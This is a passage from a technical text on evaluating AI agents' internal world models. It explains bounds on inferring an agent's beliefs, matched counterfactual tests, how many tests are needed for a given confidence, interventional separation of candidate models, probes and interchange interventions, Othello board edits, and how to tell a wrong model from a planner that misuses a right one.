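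Manski's method still gives the observer a range for each recovery rate after setting Z = 1. The range is 0.4 to 1 with treatment 1 and 0.2 to 0.8 with treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If Z were naturally 1 in 90% of patients, with the same recovery rates among them, the ranges would be 0.9 to 1 and 0.45 to 0.55. The observer could then be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can rule out more choices than this comparison does.

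Watching the agent in other environments where somebody has intervened can narrow the ranges. But if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any choice. Predictions are also less certain if the agent's beliefs are only approximately correct, or if its goal only correlates with the one the observer measures.

An observer cannot learn some of an agent's beliefs by watching it in the original environment, however long they watch. Bellot and colleagues consider a counterfactual definition of fairness, under which a decision is fair if the person would have had the same expected outcome as a member of another group. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, the agent's behaviour is consistent with it believing that group membership would make any difference within a range exactly 1 wide, and that range always includes zero. The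 observer can therefore never establish from this behaviour that the agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them even approximately fair.

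## How to test an agent's internal model

An observer who can only watch an agent has to infer its beliefs from its choices. Developers usually have access to the agent's model, so they can give it an action, record its prediction and compare that with what the action really does. A poor model can still pass a badly designed test, such as one that covers only small changes to familiar actions.

### Matched runs from one state

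Yu and colleagues propose a test protocol for world models that agents use to make decisions. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, describe a similar design for robots, although they report no results. Together they suggest the following steps:

1. State the model's purpose: the tasks, the actions available, how far ahead it must predict, and which outcomes matter, such as where a mug ends up. This defines the family of interventions. Decide now how large an error counts as a failure.
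2. In a simulator, save the state and run it forward with the original action. Then restore the state and run it again with one thing changed. Use the same random seed for both runs, so that chance events match.
3. Include actions that were common in the training data, actions that were rare, and actions that the agent's planner picks when it uses the model.
4. Change the objects and the rules too, such as the number of objects, their weight or the friction of the table. Report values inside and outside the training range separately.
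5. Include changes that should have no effect, such as a new object out of the robot's reach.
6. Give the model the same history and the same changes, and compare the difference it predicts with the true one.

The fourth step is fair only if the model can detect the change. A full mug may look like an empty one, so the model should first receive either the mug's weight or observations of the robot handling it.

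Matching the random seeds greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If the outcomes of both runs have variance σ² and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). For example, if the distance a mug travels has a standard deviation of 10 cm and ρ is 0.9, the variance of the difference is 20 cm² with matched seeds and 200 cm² without them. Matching therefore gives the same precision with a tenth as many runs.

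The table gives invented results for one mug. Each difference is the change in the distance the mug travels, in centimetres, compared with the original push.

| Change | True difference | Predicted difference | Model's error | Error of predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push slightly harder | +2 | +3 | 1 | 2 |
| Push from the side (rare in training) | −6 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| Fill the mug with water | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
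| Wax the table | +5 | +1 | 4 | 5 |
| Repaint the mug | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

For the harder push, the model's error is half the error from predicting no effect. Over the first four changes, the ratio of these errors is 14/17, or 0.82, so the model is only slightly better than predicting no effect. The action perturbation metric, discussed earlier, is a ratio of this kind. The ratio is undefined for the repainted mug because the true effect is zero. In that case, the developer should check whether the predicted 1 cm is larger than the usual variation between two predictions from identical inputs.

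As with held-out error, reporting results separately for each kind of change is better than giving one average. Yu and colleagues also suggest requiring a minimum score for predicting the effects of actions, so that realistic video can't make up for failing this test.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a developer draws interventions at random from the stated family and the model passes every test. If its true failure rate were 5%, the probability of n passes would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59 (0.0485). So 59 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

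Stricter standards need many more tests. It takes 299 to support a failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 to support one below 0.1%. A developer who wants to allow one failure must decide this in advance and run 93 tests to support the 5% limit. A good model can also fail the 59-test standard by bad luck, since a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes all 59 tests only 55% of the time.

The result applies only to interventions drawn in the same way as the tested ones. If sideways pushes make up 1% of the draws, 59 draws have a 55% chance of including none, so the model could be wrong about every sideways push without the tests showing it. Running 59 tests for each kind of intervention that matters solves this problem. The tests also have to be independent, because 59 pushes of the same mug reveal little about other mugs.

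A planner does not choose its actions at random either. A model that is wrong about one action in 50 has a 30% chance of passing all 59 tests, but if the model overrates that action, a planner may choose it every time. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend searching for plans that the model rates highly and carrying out those that are safe to try.

A model chosen from several because it passed its tests needs a new set of tests, since it may have passed by chance. If a developer tests 20 models that each fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one passes all 59 tests is 63%.

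### Interventions that separate rival models

Random tests waste effort on interventions for which every plausible model predicts the same result. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a more efficient method, Interventional Separation Selection. It starts with all the candidate models that fit the existing data. Among the permitted interventions for which two candidates predict different results, it selects the one that takes the least effort. The tester carries out this intervention on the real system and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. The tester repeats these steps until the remaining candidates predict the same results for every permitted intervention within a chosen effort limit.

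If the true model is among the candidates, the tester never discards it, so every candidate left at the end agrees with it on all permitted interventions up to that cost, including those nobody carried out. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this guarantee a certificate. Observation alone cannot provide one, because of the observational floor.

Their digit task, simplified to pure red and green ink, shows how this works. The first digit is a pointer, which selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise, and the network reports whether the selected digit is large (5 or more). Since all large digits in the available pictures are red and all small ones are green, four rules for classifying a digit fit:

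| Rule | Small red digit | Large green digit |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Small | Large |
| Colour | Large | Small |
| Large only if both shape and colour indicate it | Small | Small |
| Large if either indicates it | Large | Large |

The network might use a different rule for each of the three digits, which gives 4³ = 64 candidates. Suppose that the pointer is a 7, the left digit is a 2 and the right digit is a 9, so the network answers "large". The tester can proceed as follows:

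- Recolour the 9 green. If the answer is still "large", the network uses the shape rule or the "either" rule for the right digit. If not, it uses one of the other two. Either way, 32 candidates remain.
- Replace the 9 with a small red digit. This separates the two remaining rules for the right digit and leaves 16 candidates.
- Make the same two changes to the pointer. If the network now treats the pointer as small, it reports on the 2, and its answer changes to "small". Four candidates remain.
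- Make the same two changes to the left digit. The left digit affects the answer only when the network treats the pointer as small, so the tester also has to change the pointer. The earlier results show whether to recolour it, replace it or do both. One candidate remains.

This takes six interventions. No method can guarantee fewer, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 candidates.

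In the main experiment, ink could have any hue between green and red. Ordinary networks made no held-out errors on such pictures, but their answers differed from the shape rule on 26% of single-digit edits. Khanzadeh and colleagues then audited other networks, built so that a single internal number represents each digit. For 15 of these, the method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per picture to certify the answers to about 212 possible recolourings to within 0.05 in the output probability. Picking interventions at random until the same guarantee held took more than eight times as many.

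The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the pictures, and every certificate for those pictures was correct. For the other pictures, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

Three further networks show how the method can fail. Each computes a number for the pointer but uses a separate reading of the pointer to choose between left and right. None of the candidates has this structure. When the researchers changed only the pictures, the certificates were still correct, because some candidate always matched the network's behaviour. When they could also overwrite the pointer's number inside the network, 97% of the runs at the higher of two cost limits ended in a false certificate. All the candidates predicted that this number controls the choice, so testing that prediction would not have helped the method choose between them.

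Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates, so it makes sense to save part of the testing budget for random tests. But if the failure rate is 5%, 20 random tests have only a 64% chance of finding a failure.

The same method can test a world model. The real environment takes the place of the audited network, and the candidates are world models that fit the same logs. In the earlier steering example, one candidate might predict that steering moves the car and another that the car straightens itself. Turning the wheel once on an empty road would distinguish them. Listing the candidates is harder, and in large systems it can become impractical to search for an easy intervention that tells them apart.

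### Decoding a variable

Another approach is to look inside the model. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts some variable, such as a ball's position, from a network's internal activity. If the probe is accurate, the activity contains information about the variable, but the network may not use it.

Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks with this fault. In the version of their task with only red and green ink, the pointer's internal bit correctly indicated the size of 99% of digits in unfamiliar colours, but the output never depended on that bit. A probe would have suggested that the network classified the pointer by shape, but it used colour.

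A probe can even succeed on an untrained network. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) studied a version of Othello in which discs never change colour and any given square always gets the same colour. Their probes reconstructed the board perfectly from a network with random weights, because the list of moves alone determines the board. Anyone who uses a probe should therefore also try it on an untrained network and on the raw input.

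### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses a variable. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and records its internal activity. The researcher then reruns the network on the first input, replaces one part of its activity with the matching part from the second run, and checks how the output changes.

Suppose the pointer is 7 in the first picture and 2 in the second. If an internal number represents the size of the pointer, copying its value from the second run into the first should make the network report on the left digit of the first picture. In the networks that bypass this number, copying it doesn't change the answer.

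This is the basic test of causal abstraction, an approach that Brodjian and colleagues trace to work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues in 2021. Researchers propose a simple causal model, such as "the pointer selects a digit, and the size of that digit determines the answer", and match each of its variables to a part of the network. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if changing any variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. When no single unit represents a variable, they can search for a combination of units for which the exchange works. The more combinations they try, the more likely one is to work by chance, so they should confirm the result on new inputs.

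Other methods edit internal activity directly, often in the direction that a probe associates with a variable. But the probe was trained on activity from ordinary inputs, and the edit may produce activity unlike anything in that training data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which steers a robot policy this way, points out that a probe's high R² on the data does not imply that it will be accurate after the edit. Similarly, a world model's accuracy on held-out data does not show that it will answer interventional questions correctly.

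### Editing an Othello board

The best-known edits of this kind come from work on the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, and found that a probe could reconstruct the board from its internal activity. They then adjusted the activity until the probe indicated a board with one disc changed. The predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the changed board, which is good evidence that the network used its representation of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later got the same result with simple vector arithmetic, by describing discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

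Brodjian and colleagues tested whether this still works when the rules of the game change. They kept the network's design and training the same but varied where a player may place a disc and whether captured discs flip. They edited each network in three ways. Two used probes, and the third used an inverse map, a separate network that converts a board directly into internal activity. A score of +1 means the predictions match the edited board, and −1 means they match the original.

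| Rules | Probe accuracy (1 is perfect) | Vector edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Simpler placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Probe accuracy does not predict whether an edit works. In the game with perfect probe accuracy, all three methods failed. Each square in that game always has the same colour, so the training data contain no examples of which moves would be legal if a square had the other colour. The network can predict moves perfectly without representing colour separately, so there may be no separate colour representation for an edit to change.

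A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. With simpler placement and no flips, the inverse map failed when the researchers trained it on positions from all stages of the game, but scored +0.86 when they trained it for a single stage. The network could respond to an edited board, so the first failure was due to the editing method.

*MetaOthello* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on probes alone. It trained networks on several variants of Othello at once and compared the probes for each variant. A probe from one variant could edit boards in another about as well as that variant's own probe, even when the two probes were only moderately similar.

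### Edits that have to last

An edit to a world model should affect more than the next prediction. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Simple probes found the paddle almost perfectly and the ball fairly well. In one model, IRIS, larger shifts along a probe's direction changed the next prediction more. But the experiment measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball appeared in the right place. Almost any large disturbance would probably change the prediction.

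Liu and Chen (2026) use a stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their recurrent model predicts the motion of two colliding objects using a state of 192 numbers, which it updates at each step. They changed this state once to represent a different velocity for one object, then ran the model for 12 steps without further input. They compared the result with that of a simulator given the same velocity change.

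First they checked that the model predicted the right trajectory when it received the new velocity as an ordinary input. Without this check, they couldn't have told whether an edit failed because of the edit itself or because of the model. They also tried random edits of the same size, and edits meant for the other object or for another moment, none of which should have worked.

Changing the 192 numbers by a combination of four patterns was enough to redirect the trajectory. Liu and Chen then fixed the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained models, requiring at least 80% of edits to succeed. In futures without a collision, 87%, 100% and 71% of edits succeeded, and in futures with one, 91%, 92% and 97% did. Two of the three models therefore met the standard in both cases, as Liu and Chen had required in advance. Edits to an object's position did not pass the controls.

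The main models had trained on trajectories with changed velocities, so this success is weak evidence of what a model learns from observation alone. However, a version trained without such trajectories still predicted about 88% of futures correctly when given two changed velocity components as input.

The effect of an edit can move to other parts of the state. In a follow-up paper, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) found that after one step the original four patterns accounted for only 1% to 14% of the difference between the edited and unedited states. The difference still had a simple structure, but its directions depended on the trajectory. A researcher who looked only at the original patterns would wrongly conclude that the edit had faded.

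Some models predict well but have no internal state that can be steered with probes. Brodjian and colleagues trained a network on a simple world in which two discs move at constant velocity and each observation is a single row of pixels. A probe accounted for 87% of the variance in the discs' positions and velocities, but probe-based edits failed to move a disc, scoring −0.10 and −0.16. The inverse map scored better, at +0.59, apparently because it wrote a partly drawn version of the next frame into the network. They suggest that the network predicts each frame mainly by shifting and refining recent ones, without computing where the discs are in two dimensions.

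If so, a different training task might make the network represent positions more explicitly. The researchers trained a version that had to draw each frame from a viewpoint it was given only after forming its state. In a world with eight-pixel observations, this raised one probe-based method's score from +0.21 to +0.55 and the other's from −0.07 to +0.42.

### Changing the world and changing the network

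Intervening in the world shows what an action does. Giving the model a different action shows what it predicts for that action, and editing its internal activity shows how it reaches that prediction. A successful edit does not by itself show that the prediction is right.

A model might wrongly learn that heavier mugs slide further. If a researcher increases the weight represented in its internal state, the model predicts a longer slide, which shows that it uses this variable. But pushing a heavier mug in the real world would show that the prediction is wrong. Another model might predict every push correctly even though no known edit can change the weight it represents.

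The edits to Othello boards and moving objects are more informative than most because the researchers compared the results with the rules of the game or with a simulator. This comparison tests whether the model uses a variable correctly, as well as whether it uses it at all. An edit may still put the network into a state that no real input would produce. With simpler placement and flips, the inverse map scored +0.78 for boards that could occur in a game and +0.61 for boards that could not.

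### When nobody can restore the state

Only a simulator can return to exactly the same state. For physical robots, Yu and colleagues suggest controlled resets on a tabletop, a simulated copy of the real scene, tasks designed to let a robot try different actions from nearly the same state, or pairs of similar moments in recorded data.

Resetting a tabletop scene by hand is often good enough. A person can put the mug back on a mark, and the robot can repeat the same push several times. The variation between these identical trials shows how much outcomes can differ by chance. Detecting an effect smaller than this takes many repetitions. A simulated copy allows exact resets, but the results are only as accurate as its physics.

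Testing the model against similar moments in recorded data is riskier because the data may be confounded. The log can still give the correct average effect of pushing a mug if neither the operator nor the model knew how heavy it was. But that average may be wrong if the operator lifted the mug first and the log omits this, because the operator may have chosen the push to suit the weight.

When resets are impossible, as with patients or traffic, the best option is to choose between acceptable actions at random and compare the average outcomes with the model's predictions. This takes more trials because the two groups are not matched. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, as before, measuring an average difference with a standard error of 1 cm takes 200 unmatched trials of each action, compared with 20 matched pairs. Such an experiment also tests only average effects, which a model could get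 right while being wrong about which patients benefit.

If even randomisation is out of the question, developers can at least check the model's predictions against the ranges that Manski's method gives.

### A wrong model or a planner that ignores a right one

An agent that fails a task may have a bad model, or it may use a good model badly. The success rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring the exploitability gap, which is the performance the model predicts for the chosen plan minus the plan's actual performance. A large gap means the planner has found a plan that works only in the model.

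However, a small gap does not rule out errors in the model. The table shows three invented agents that each chose a plan with a 40% success rate when one with an 80% success rate was available.

| Chosen plan, predicted | Chosen plan, real | Better plan, predicted | Better plan, real | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 80% | 80% | The model overrates the chosen plan |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 80% | The model underrates the better plan |
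| 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% | The planner did not find or use the better plan |

The gap is 50 points for the first agent and zero for the other two. To tell those two apart, the tester has to check what each model predicts for the better plan, which might come from a simulator search or a human demonstration. Sometimes no better plan exists. To identify these cases, Yang and colleagues propose a regret measure that compares the executed plan with the best alternative in the same physical situation. If the regret is zero, no other plan would have done better.

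Swapping components gives more direct evidence. If the planner does much better with predictions from an accurate simulator, the model's errors were limiting it. If it does no better, the problem is elsewhere, perhaps in the search or in how the agent scores outcomes. The tester can also replace the model's predictions with false ones that make a different action look best. If the planner still chooses the same action, it isn't using the model's predictions.

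This is harder when one network both predicts and acts, as in the language-model agents that did well in ALFWorld despite poor predictions. Editing the part of the state that represents an object should change both the prediction and the choice of action. If only the prediction changes, the agent is probably not using that part of its model to act. Testers can also infer probabilities from the agent's choices, as in the flooded cellar example, and compare them with what it predicts when asked. If the agent gives the probability of a flood as 0.2 but sends plumbers as though the probability were 0.4, correcting its predictions may not change what it does.
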